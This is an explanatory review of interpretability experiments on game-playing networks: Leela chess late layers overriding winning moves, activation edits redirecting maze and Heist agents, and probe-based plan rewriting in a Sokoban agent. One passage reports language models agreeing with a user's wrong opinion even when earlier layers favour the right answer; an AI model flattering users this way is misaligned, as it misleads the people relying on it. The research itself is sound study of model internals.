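In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. In the example, it estimates a 99.8% chance of winning after the queen capture and a 0.3% chance after the queen retreat.

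Each rating comes from a separate run, so this doesn't mean that Leela knew which move was better and played the other one. In the run that chose the move, the network had only the position before the move, where the win is one step further away, and its value head produced a single rating. Sandmann and colleagues examined that rating too:

| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win, after the winning move |
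|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

*Average predictions of the value head, for the player to move in the puzzle*

Before the move, the value head on average assigns a higher probability to a loss than to a win in the forgotten puzzles. In the example, it gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning a position in which Black can force mate. The policy and value outputs of that run therefore agree, and both miss the win.

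The low rating makes sense if the value head predicts the result of the game when a player with Leela's policy continues it. The rating should then match the average of the ratings after every legal move, weighted by the policy. Sandmann and colleagues computed this average and got a 23.0% chance of a win, close to the 21.6% that the value head gives directly. The winning move contributes 12.8 of the 23.0 percentage points, since it has an average probability of 16.9% and leads to a win about 76% of the time.

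The match holds only on average. In the example, the same calculation gives about 6%, almost all of it from the queen capture, while the direct rating is 1.4%. The match also doesn't mean that the network carries out this calculation internally, since training on game results would push the value head towards the same number. But it does count against the possibility that the value head finds the best option and outputs that option's value, because its average win estimate before the move would then have to be at least 75.6%.

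The activations might still contain a separate value for each move that neither output uses properly. A researcher could look for these values by training a probe on activations from the original position to predict the rating each move would get in its own run. Swapping the probed values of the winning move and the chosen move would then show whether they affect the choice.

### Comparing the network with its training target

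Leela's tree search does compare the positions that different moves lead to, and the policy head learns to imitate that search. Sandmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the search also misses the winning moves. If it did, the network would only be doing what it was trained to do.

When run on every forgotten puzzle with the settings that had generated the network's training data, the search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the policy head would have learned to play the winning move. In 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, the policy read out after layer 13 was closer to the search result than the final output was, compared with 7.3% of the solved puzzles.

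Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network is at fault, not its training objective. Such positions probably never occurred in training, and the network applies a general tendency that helped in training to some positions where it does harm.

In normal play, the search corrects most of these errors. By definition, Leela solves none of the forgotten puzzles when it evaluates only one position. It solves 53.7% when it evaluates up to 8 positions, 92.0% with up to 128 and 99.1% with up to 2,048. The search depends on the value head to do this. In the 49 puzzles where the training search failed to favour the winning move, it was usually because the value head rated the position after that move as lost.

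### Steering against caution

The moves that replaced the solutions tended to be safe ones, so Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To measure this, they used the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, which earlier work had used as probe targets. For a term $c$, such as king safety, they calculated how much each legal move $m$ changes it and averaged the changes using the policy read from layer $\ell$:

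$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

If a layer gives 75% to a move that improves king safety by 0.4 and 25% to one that reduces it by 0.2, the average change, weighted by these percentages, is an improvement of 0.25. Across 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early and middle layers put more weight on moves that create threats or expose the enemy king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

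To test whether this shift causes the errors, they changed the activations $h$ on every square after one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\overline{\lVert h\rVert}\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

The vector $g$ is the average gradient of the final policy's $\Delta c$, the direction in which a small change to the activations most increases the term. The factor $\overline{\lVert h\rVert}$ is the average length of the activations at that layer. With a negative $\alpha$, the network gives less weight to improving the term.

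They measured the effect on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, of which the unaltered network solves 88.6%. Putting less weight after layer 13 on reducing the opponent's threats raised the solve rate the most, to 92.4%. They chose the strength of this change on one half of the puzzles and measured the solve rate on the other half, repeating this with 200 random splits. When they also chose the term and the layer this way, the solve rate was almost the same, at 92.3%.

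At the best strength, $\alpha = -0.5$, the network solved 519 puzzles that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved. At the same strength, it also solved 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles, which had not been used to choose that strength. For all four safety-related terms, performance improved when the network gave less weight to safety.

This is a strong intervention because the added vector is half as long as the average activation. The safety-related directions did much better than 50 random directions whose strengths Sandmann and colleagues chose in the same way, so general disturbance is a poor explanation for the gain.

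### Does steering simply favour attacking moves?

Puzzles are an unusual test of caution because each has a winning move, usually a forceful one. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, check or sacrifice, while Leela chooses a quiet move in 68.3%. An intervention that favoured attacking moves everywhere would make Leela solve more puzzles even if it had nothing to do with lookahead.

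In the main example, the final output gives 37.0% to the queen retreat, 5.8% to the winning capture, and 0.3% or less to every other capture. The retreat's logit is about 1.9 higher than the winning capture's. If an intervention added 2 to the logit of every capture, the winning one would become the top choice, even though the intervention contains no information about which capture wins.

The puzzles that no layer had solved also fit this explanation. Steering solved 34.4% of them, and there was no earlier solution to restore, since the lens had never ranked the winning move first. The published percentages imply that these puzzles account for about 240 of the 519 gains. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the lens can miss a solution. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that adding a vector to an early layer of a language model can make it answer correctly even though the lens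 finds no answer for another 20 or more layers.

Steering did recover a larger share of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, 62.4%, which is expected if it restored solutions the network had already found. But the winning move in those puzzles may also have been closer to the top choice before steering, and so needed less steering. Comparing forgotten and never-solved puzzles in which the winning move had the same final probability before steering would separate the two explanations.

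Sandmann and colleagues tested a narrower version of the objection, that their safety terms merely mark certain types of move. For 31 Stockfish terms, they measured how well each one distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidates. Terms that did this better also tended to steer better, with correlations of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles and 0.37 for the overall solve rate. All four safety-related terms steered better than this relationship predicts, though the player's own king safety did so only slightly.

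So the type of move explains part of the effect but probably not all of it. But the test doesn't rule out a broader preference for attack, because a term for threats can favour aggressive play in ways that those four categories miss.

Steering much earlier, after layer 2, recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In these puzzles, the lens readings stayed close to the original ones through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the winning move's gain in log odds appeared in the last layer. Early steering therefore seems to weaken the late shift towards safe moves instead of helping the network find a better solution. But a late shift towards attacking moves in general would produce the same pattern.

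The two explanations can both be partly right. The steering vector is the same for every square and every puzzle, so it can't identify the winning move by itself. It may favor attacking moves in general, while the lookahead helps determine which of them the network chooses. Cutting the L12H12 entry during steering would show how much the recovered solutions depend on that lookahead. Steering could also be tested on the altered boards from the patching experiments, which closely resemble the puzzles but make the winning move less attractive to the unsteered network. If the steered network plays the same move on boards where it no longer works, the steering is promoting attacks whether or not they are sound.

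On either explanation, the experiment shows that a safety-related direction can change Leela's choice, but not that Leela compares moves by assigning each one a safety score or value.

### Evidence from other networks

Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes, but ran their causal experiments on only one. They also don't know which parts of the network produce the shift towards safe moves. The Stockfish terms are stand-ins for whatever the network represents. The analysis considers only a move's immediate effect on the position, so it may miss dangers that appear later in the line.

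Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in a newer Leela network. In the position where the queen can capture on h7 with mate, the network ranked a pawn capture on g7 higher, at 35.8%. They traced this ranking to features that overweight defensive considerations around White's pawn on g2. The result independently supports the idea that caution can outweigh a winning move, but it comes from a single position, and the higher-ranked move was itself a capture with check.

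Some language models show the same pattern. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested a small model with prompts in which the labels on the examples override the meaning of the text. The lens found the right answer almost 100% of the time in the middle layers but never by layer 14 of 16, and activation patching also located the change in the late layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tested whether models agree with a user's wrong opinion. In two smaller models, support for the right answer peaked before the final layer and then declined, but in a model with 70 billion parameters it rose steadily to the end.

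## Telling a goal's location from its value in maze-solving policies

An agent's route through a maze can depend on where its network represents the goal and on how strongly the goal attracts it. Changing either one could redirect the agent, so redirection alone doesn't show which one the researchers changed. Mini and colleagues redirected a maze-solving mouse by editing a single activation, and a reader questioned whether they had changed the mouse's motivation or only its information.

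### The mouse and its two destinations

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze agents that differed in where the cheese appeared during training. For agent $n$, the cheese appeared on a random free square in the top-right $n \times n$ area of each maze. In their main experiment $n$ was 1, so the cheese was always in the corner.

Mini and colleagues mostly studied the agent with $n = 5$. Walking to the corner did not guarantee this agent the reward, because the cheese could be on any free square of the training area. Training therefore favored some response to the cheese as well as a tendency to go to the top right.

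The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, in which each activation depends only on nearby activations in the previous layer. It receives a 64×64 colour image of the maze and has no memory, so it chooses each action from the current image alone. The mouse starts in the bottom left and can move in four directions or stand still.

Only one direct route connects any two squares in these mazes. The mouse's routes to the cheese and to the corner usually start the same and then split at one square, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. The mouse's move there shows which destination it is heading for.

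### Which distances predict the choice

Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training area. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting success would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression on three distances correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of held-out mazes. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger.

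| Distance | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|
| Straight line from the cheese to the top-right square | 75.9% |
| Path from the decision square to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | 81.7% |

A reward $R$ at the end of a path of $d$ steps has a discounted value of $\gamma^d R$, so an agent that weighed its destinations by discounted reward would not need their straight-line distance from the decision square. Mini and colleagues conclude, however, that seeing cheese nearby helps to trigger the pursuit, even when the path to it is long.

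The evidence for this is fairly weak. The two distances from the decision square have a correlation of 0.89, and leaving out the straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Mini and colleagues also fitted the regression to each of the 13 agents from $n = 3$ to $n = 15$. The coefficient for the straight-line distance was negative in nine agents, zero in three and positive in one, while the coefficients for the other two distances were negative in all 13.

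Path length also matters. In two mazes with the same straight-line distances, the mouse was far less likely to go for the cheese when the path was longer.

### Channels that follow the cheese

The eleven cheese-tracking channels are in a layer with 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations (32,768 in total). The team found one of the eleven, channel 55, while looking through the channels that changed when they removed the cheese from a maze. Its activations were positive at the cheese and slightly negative elsewhere. Setting them all to zero made the mouse slightly less drawn to the cheese and had no other visible effect. The team found the other ten channels by eye.

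To test what these channels carry, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of all eleven with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should not change the policy's behavior, even though the walls are different. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in different places.

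The 40% includes every change of action, even those that don't lead towards the donor's cheese, though the examples suggest that many do. When the donor's cheese was near the top-right corner, the mouse went to that location in its own maze. When the donor's cheese was far from the corner, the mouse usually went to the corner, as it often does when real cheese is that far away.

As a control, they also replaced eleven channels picked at random from the rest, and measured the average change in the action probabilities over all free squares of 30 mazes:

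| Channels replaced | Donor with cheese in the same place | Donor with cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location makes a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. But these channels also have the larger effect when the location stays the same, which they shouldn't if they carried only the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked unusually influential channels, and note that this measure can't distinguish many tiny shifts from a large shift at a few important squares.

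### Sending the mouse to a chosen square

Mini and colleagues then manually set one activation in channel 55 to 5.5, at the grid position corresponding to a target square, and let the rest of the network run as usual. When they made this edit at every step, the mouse often walked to the target and ignored the cheese. This meets the standard for redirection because the researchers had specified the destination beforehand.

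They measured the effect with a score for each target square, based on the probabilities of the $t$ actions on the shortest path to it:

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

The score is a typical probability per step, so long and short paths are comparable. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average score over all squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to 1.0. They had tuned both strengths to make the edits more effective.

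The scores are not success rates. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow the path without deviating 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695, 2.6% of the time. It would reach the target more often than that, because it can stand still or turn back and still arrive.

Editing seven of the channels together worked much better for targets near the route from the start to the top-right corner. The average score was about 0.9 for targets on that route, but it fell below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away and stayed near 0.2 up to 50 steps, about what a mouse choosing at random among its five actions would score. The edit still helped at every distance, because the unedited mouse was heading elsewhere and scored even lower. Without having run the statistics, one of the team guessed that the success rates in the largest mazes were about 50% for the top-left corner and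 14% for the bottom right.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks cheese through mechanisms they didn't find. A single high activation is also an imperfect copy of the pattern that real cheese produces, which may explain part of the gap.

Researchers still know little about how the later layers turn a marked location into a route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of how paths compete in a Sokoban network, lists the maze study among works that find representations without analysing the algorithm that uses them.

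### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team also steered the mouse with whole-layer vectors. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse on its starting square both times. The cheese vector $c$ is the difference between the two sets of activations. They then added $\alpha c$ to the activations at every step.

With $\alpha = -1$ and the mouse on its starting square, this gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. Once the mouse has moved, $c$ comes from a different position, so the subtraction is no longer guaranteed to work, but it usually did. In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector substantially lowered the probability of taking the cheese route at the decision square. Random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent.

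Subtracting the vector could have made the mouse lose interest in cheese generally, or it could have stopped the network from registering cheese at that spot. A general loss of interest should apply wherever the cheese is, but the vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. In several mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect on the mouse's moves as removing the cheese, but in at least one it did not, so it is only approximately true that the subtraction hides the cheese.

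Adding the cheese vector, with $\alpha = 1$, did not make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese. This makes sense if the vector carries information about the cheese's location, since the network already has that information.

Turner, who supervised the project, tried the method on the other agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Subtracting the cheese vector had essentially the same effect on all of them except the $n = 1$ agent, which never goes out of its way for cheese. The result was less clear for the $n = 2$ agent, which rarely does.

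Turner also made a vector for the other destination by taking the activations for a maze with a corridor added to the extreme top-right corner and subtracting those for the same maze without the corridor. Adding this vector strongly attracted the mouse to the corner in many mazes but had little effect in some small ones. In one maze, the effect was minor at half strength, clear at full strength, and not much greater at five times full strength. At 20 times, the mouse tended to go down or left. Subtracting the vector didn't make the mouse avoid the corner.

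Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. Mini and colleagues suspect that the network tracks the priority of going to the corner, and that the top-right vector raises this priority. However, the two mazes used to compute the vector differ only in their walls, so it may instead encode that a corridor leads to a certain place. One of Turner's transfer tests fits this second explanation, because a vector made in a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger one. A small maze fills only part of the image, so its top-right corner is nearer the middle of the image, where a vector that marks a place would send the mouse.

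### Belief or motivation?

The team first published these results in a blog post, which described channel 55 as part of the agent's cheese-seeking motivation. A reader asked why the channel was not "simply encoding the agent's belief about where the cheese is". Moving the cheese should change the agent's information about the cheese, not how much the agent wants it.

One of the team replied that changing the agent's representation of the cheese's location is one way of changing its "cheese-seeking motivation", by which they meant the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a region of the maze. That region moves with the cheese if there is any. Any motivation must eventually consist of simple operations that are not themselves motivations, so finding that one part only marks a location is not an objection.

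Another reply gave an empirical reason. Several channels mark the same cheese, but they seem to start different computations that encourage the mouse to pursue it under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while channel 42 could attract the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

The reader accepted that editing a belief can redirect the mouse but didn't expect this to work as a general method of control, because nobody could reliably predict how a given change of belief would affect the behaviour of a more capable agent making complicated plans. Editing the agent's values, if it has a separate part for them, might avoid this problem. The team member agreed that belief edits wouldn't give that kind of control and said the aim was to understand how motivations are built.

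Much of this disagreement is about what the word "motivation" covers, but experiments can settle whether anything in these channels represents how attractive the cheese is, separately from where it is. So far the evidence favours location alone. Channel 55's activations move with the cheese, the cheese vector works only when the cheese is near its original position, and adding that vector doesn't make the mouse pursue the cheese more. In this report's terms, channel 55 carries a goal-location signal that steers the mouse's path.

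### An experiment that would separate the two

To test for attraction, a researcher could keep the cheese and the corner in place, vary only the height of the cheese-tracking channels' peak at the cheese's location, and measure the log odds of the cheese route against the corner route at the decision square. If the peak only marks a location, the log odds should jump once the peak is high enough to affect later layers, then level off. If its height represents attraction, the log odds should keep rising as the peak grows.

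This experiment must hold the pull of the corner constant. One check is whether the ratio between the probabilities of taking the corner route and turning back stays the same, since editing the cheese's attraction should not change it. Adding the cheese vector is close to one run of this experiment, as it roughly doubles the normal strength of the cheese signal near the start. This had no effect, which suggests that the signal marks the cheese's location rather than its value, but the attraction might also have already been at its maximum.

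A steady rise would still be hard to interpret, because a higher peak might mean that the network is more certain there is cheese. To separate certainty from value, a researcher could train a mouse on two equally visible foods, such as cheese worth 10 points and bread worth 2. In a test maze with both foods the same distance from a fork, the mouse should choose the cheese. The researcher would then swap the heights of the two peaks without moving them. The mouse should now choose the bread if the heights represent how much each food is worth, but still choose the cheese if the peaks only mark locations. Mini and colleagues' agent couldn't be used for this test because it had only one kind of reward.

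### From location to direction

A follow-up project on the same network examined its last convolutional layer, where information about the maze has to become a direction of movement. It compared mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one maze and right in the other. Channel 121 had a high total activation when the path led up and a low one otherwise. Channel 73 showed the same pattern for paths that led right.

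The project then selected decision squares where the total in channel 73 was above 30:

| Location of the cheese | Mouse goes right, towards the cheese | Mouse goes right, towards the corner | Mouse goes another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the training area | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Outside the training area | 33% | 65% | 2% |

The channel predicts the mouse's next move equally well whether or not the cheese is where it was in training, but it reliably indicates the way to the cheese only when it is. By this stage, the signal represents a direction, which can lead to either the cheese or the corner. The project's author proposes that many such components each push the mouse in one direction, some because of the cheese and some because of the corner, and that the mouse moves in the direction with the strongest total push.

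The project tested the effect of channel 121 by setting it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before. This supports the claim that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, because going up is usually a mistake in these mazes. But any edit that weakened upward movement would have helped, and so might a general disturbance that made the mouse less likely to head for the top right. A better test would be to repeat the ablation with the cheese in the top left, where it should lower the success rate.

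### Choosing between several targets

The mouse studied by Mini and colleagues chose between an object and a place it had learned to visit. A more recent master's thesis studied an agent in Heist, a related maze game where it has several visible objects to choose from. The agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. The thesis used a smaller network, with five convolutional layers.

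The main test maze was a cross with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to any object, including the gem, but it took the blue key first in 93% of trials. It evidently followed the order learned in training rather than the shortest way to the reward.

The thesis did not find separate channels for separate objects. The same channels responded to all four, but at different average levels. Adding one number to every activation in a layer was enough to change the target:

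| Layer | Number added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late convolutional layer | 0 | Blue key first in 93% of trials |
| Late convolutional layer | +4.8 | Green key first in 94% |
| Late convolutional layer | −5.8 | Red key first in 52% |
| Earlier convolutional layer | +0.3 | Red key first in 75% |

The results count against reading the activation levels as values that the network compares to pick a target. Adding the same amount to every such value would not change their order or the network's choice of target, just as adding a state value to every move's score does not change a chess network's choice of move. The evidence is not decisive, because the later layers are nonlinear and could turn an equal shift into an unequal one.

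The thesis attributes the results to what it calls spatial gating, in which strongly negative activations mark the regions that the agent still has to visit and fade as it collects the objects there. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. On this account, adding a positive number to the whole layer would imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. The thesis leaves open why a negative number should favour the red key.

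To test the explanation, its author set the activations to zero in three regions of the cross maze. The agent could still walk there, but it went to the remaining region in 100% of trials. It still avoided the zeroed regions when the author shuffled the objects between the arms. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels sufficed, and leaving out just one of them lowered the success rate by up to 25%. Zero is within the normal range of these activations. In other experiments, which raised the activation at a single location, most successful edits needed values above 99.9% of normal ones, so they are weaker evidence of how the network normally works.

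Of the signals in these maze studies, spatial gating comes closest to selecting between targets. The main test left only one region open, so it showed that the network can exclude a region but not that it ranks those that remain. A researcher could test for ranking by leaving two arms open, making the activations more negative in one than in the other, and then swapping the levels. If the agent's choice followed the more negative arm, and intermediate levels gave intermediate preferences, the signal would rank the targets. It would take a further test to show whether the ranking reflects reward or only the order in which the agent learned to collect things.

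### Changing the map

Other researchers have changed an agent's representation of the maze without changing the goal. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained transformers on mazes written as text. The text lists which neighbouring squares are connected, then gives a start and a target, and the model writes the path. They found internal features that each stand for one connection. When they switched on the feature for a connection that didn't exist, the model could write a path through the wall.

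Switching a feature on generally worked better than switching one off. In one of the two models, switching features on produced the right new path in 35% of cases. Switching them off never worked in that model, because it already failed on the longer text that the switch-off tests required. The successful edits clearly change a belief, since the target stays the same and the path changes to fit the altered map. They therefore also show that the model uses its map to find the path, which Mini and colleagues could not show with a marked destination.

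A probe can also read a goal's location from activations that don't affect the model's actions when changed. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a language model with 20 billion parameters a grid as text and asked it to walk to a goal. From the activations just before the model began to reason, a probe located the goal to within two squares on average, even in the largest grids. They then patched in activations from a grid where the goal or the agent had been moved. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probe had read the map did not change the model's actions. The actions changed only when they patched all layers at once, either at the grid text or immediately before the action.

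Replacing the activations for the grid's text at every layer is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, so the success of this patch provides little evidence about which internal signal the model uses. The probe can decode the goal's location from the positions it reads, but the experiments have so far not shown that the model uses the information there. Arghal and colleagues call these patching experiments preliminary and suggest that the information may be spread over many layers.

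### Features found through the value output

Unlike the edits to the maze agents, the analysis in *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) started from the network's estimate of value. The agent played CoinRun, a game in which a character runs to a coin at the end of a level. The researchers calculated how much each activation in the third of five convolutional layers contributed to the value estimate, and grouped the contributions into a few features. Some features responded to coins, which usually raised the estimate, and others to dangers such as buzzsaws and enemies, which usually lowered it.

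They then blinded the agent to one feature at a time. If $v$ is the feature's direction, they changed the next layer's weights so that it received

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$$

which removes everything along $v$ and leaves the rest of the activations alone. They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels:

| Agent | Killed by a buzzsaw | Killed by an enemy moving left | Killed by an enemy moving right |
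|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edits were selective. Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaws about 34 times as deadly and had no measurable effect on the other dangers. The other edit also increased deaths from enemies moving right, possibly because some enemies changed direction. Removing the buzzsaw feature only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent died from them in 32.20% of levels, so the network must have other ways to detect them.

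Hilton and colleagues found these features through the value estimate, but the layer they edited feeds both the value output and the policy output. The policy could use the buzzsaw's location directly, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent avoids buzzsaws because they lower the value estimate.

Langosco and colleagues also used CoinRun, where their agent's policy and value estimate learned different substitutes for the coin. The value estimate depended on reaching the wall at the right-hand end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When they made the wall passable, the value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, the agent went through and kept moving right while the estimate fell.

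## Redirecting a Sokoban agent by rewriting its decoded plan

The maze experiments mostly changed where a network represented its goal, and the network still had to find a route there. In Sokoban, researchers can decode a whole route from the agent's activations, so they can rewrite part of it and check whether the agent follows the new route.

### Sokoban and the DRC network

Bush and colleagues used boards of 8×8 squares with four boxes, four targets and some walls. The player moves up, down, left or right and pushes a box by stepping onto its square. It can't pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner can't be moved again, so the level can't be finished unless that corner is a target. A box can also block a corridor that the player still needs to enter. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 more for finishing the level, and it loses 0.01 per step. Pushing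 the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a point right away, but it can put the 10 points out of reach.

Guez and colleagues named their network the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer whose activations form a grid, here with 32 activations for each square of the board. The most studied version has a stack of three such layers and runs the whole stack three times before each action. On each pass, the bottom layer also receives the top layer's previous output. Because the network is recurrent, it can continue an unfinished computation after the agent has moved.

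### Extra time to compute

Guez and colleagues tested whether trained agents benefit from such extra computation by making them stand still for up to ten steps, now called thinking steps, at the start of a level. With these steps, DRC agents solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network without the grid structure did not improve. The board does not change during thinking steps, so the gain must come from the additional passes.

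Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and found a similar gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps, with a slight drop beyond 16. On levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

This could mean that the network uses the time to plan, or that more passes improve its representation of the board in some general way. To narrow this down, Bush and colleagues built levels where one box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target blocks the corridor and loses the level. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor had length 2, two steps at length 10 and three at length 14.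 Evidently some computation has to progress along the corridor before the agent's first push, but the timing doesn't show what the network is computing.

### Reading a plan square by square

To find out, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things about every square of the board:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction in which the agent will move when it next steps onto the square, or "never" if it won't step there again.
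- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't do so again.

The correct label for each square depends on what the agent does in the rest of the level, so the researchers labelled the squares after it finished. Each probe received only one layer's 32 activations for the square it was classifying.

The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore scored the probes by macro F1. The F1 score for "up" combines the share of the probe's "up" predictions that are right with the share of true "up" squares that it finds. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five answers, so a probe that always predicts "never" gets about 0.2.

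The probes scored 0.80 to 0.86 for the agent's direction, depending on the layer, and 0.87 to 0.93 for the boxes. Probes given the square's contents instead of its activations scored 0.23 and 0.25, hardly better than always predicting "never".

That baseline is easy to beat because the contents of one square contain almost no information about the route to a target. When the probes also received the eight surrounding squares, the input-only scores rose to 0.46 and 0.52, while the scores from the activations improved only a little. A stronger control would use the whole board. Bush and colleagues also probed the network at many points in training and found that most of the information appeared early, which suggests that the network's design alone doesn't account for it.

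They also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of actions, such as "left, left, up". Each probe used all of a layer's activations to predict the agent's action a set number of steps ahead, from one to ten. These probes only slightly outperformed the input-only baseline, so the network seems to organise its plan by place instead of by time.

The network makes 15 extra passes during five thinking steps, and the decoded plan became more accurate over these passes. Accuracy here means agreement with what the agent later did, so it would also rise if the network were just settling on a bad plan. But thinking steps also help the agent solve more levels, which suggests that at least some of the plans improve.

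### Sending the agent the long way round

A probe has a weight vector $w_k$ for each answer $k$, and its score for that answer is $w_k \cdot g$, where $g$ stands for the square's activations. To write an answer into a square, Bush and colleagues added the vector to the activations:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

This raises the probe's score for $k$ by $\lVert w_k \rVert^2$, so the arithmetic alone makes the probe more likely to output $k$. Whether the agent also changes its route depends on how the network uses these activations.

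In one set of levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can reach them by a short path or a long one. Left alone, it takes the short path. The intervention has two parts:

1. At every step, add the "never" vector for the agent's approach direction to each square of the short path.
2. Add the vector for the appropriate direction, such as "down", to the first square of the long path, and stop once the agent has stepped onto it.

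Only the first square of the long path gets a direction, so the network has to work out the directions for the remaining squares. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent took the long path and then solved the level.

Another set of levels tests the boxes' routes. Three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short route or a long one. The intervention is the same, but uses the vectors for box push direction. Each set contains 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

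Bush and colleagues intervened on one layer at a time, using five separately trained probes. As a baseline, they used vectors from five random probes, scaled to a similar size:

| Route changed | Layer | Probe's macro F1 | Success with trained vectors | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 1 | 0.80 | 94.6% | 33.7% (± 32.7) |
| Agent's | 2 | 0.86 | 90.1% | 29.8% (± 36.8) |
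| Agent's | 3 | 0.85 | 98.8% | 27.8% (± 37.9) |
| Box's | 1 | 0.87 | 56.2% | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| Box's | 2 | 0.93 | 72.7% | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| Box's | 3 | 0.87 | 80.6% | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

*The ± figures are standard deviations over the five random probes.*

### What a baseline near 30% means

In five of the six conditions, random vectors, which have no connection with "never" or "down", still sent the agent the long way in about 30% of cases. This is probably because the levels have only two routes, so anything that spoils the short one leaves the long one as the obvious alternative. Some of the trained vectors' success could have the same cause.

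The random probes also differed widely from one another, which the average does not show. For the agent's route in layer 3, their mean success rate was 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one of the five must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels, and others must have done much worse than the average. Five random probes are too few to estimate how often an arbitrary vector of this size would work.

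Even so, the trained vectors did far better in most conditions. Their results were also consistent, with all five trained probes having almost the same success rate for the agent's route in layer 3. The difference was clearest for the box's route in the same layer, where trained vectors worked in 80.6% of cases and random ones almost never worked. It was least clear for the box's route in layer 1, where it was less than twice the spread of the baseline.

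Levels with one short route and two long ones would make a better test. The researchers would mark the short route "never", write a direction at the start of one long route, and check whether the agent takes that route. If the intervention only steers the agent away from the short route, its choice between the long routes should not depend on where they wrote the direction.

### Excluding a route is different from lowering its value

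In an appendix, Bush and colleagues added only the direction vectors and left out the "never" vectors. The success rate fell for both the agent's and the boxes' routes, but much more for the agent's. They infer that the network plans the agent's route largely by avoiding squares marked "never", and relies on this less when planning the boxes' routes. Much of the high success rate for the agent's route therefore comes from marking the short path "never".

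Marking a route "never" excludes it without lowering its estimated value, because the "never" vector encodes the prediction that the agent won't go there. If the network did hold a value for each route, a researcher could gradually lower the short route's value and find the point at which the agent switches to the long one.

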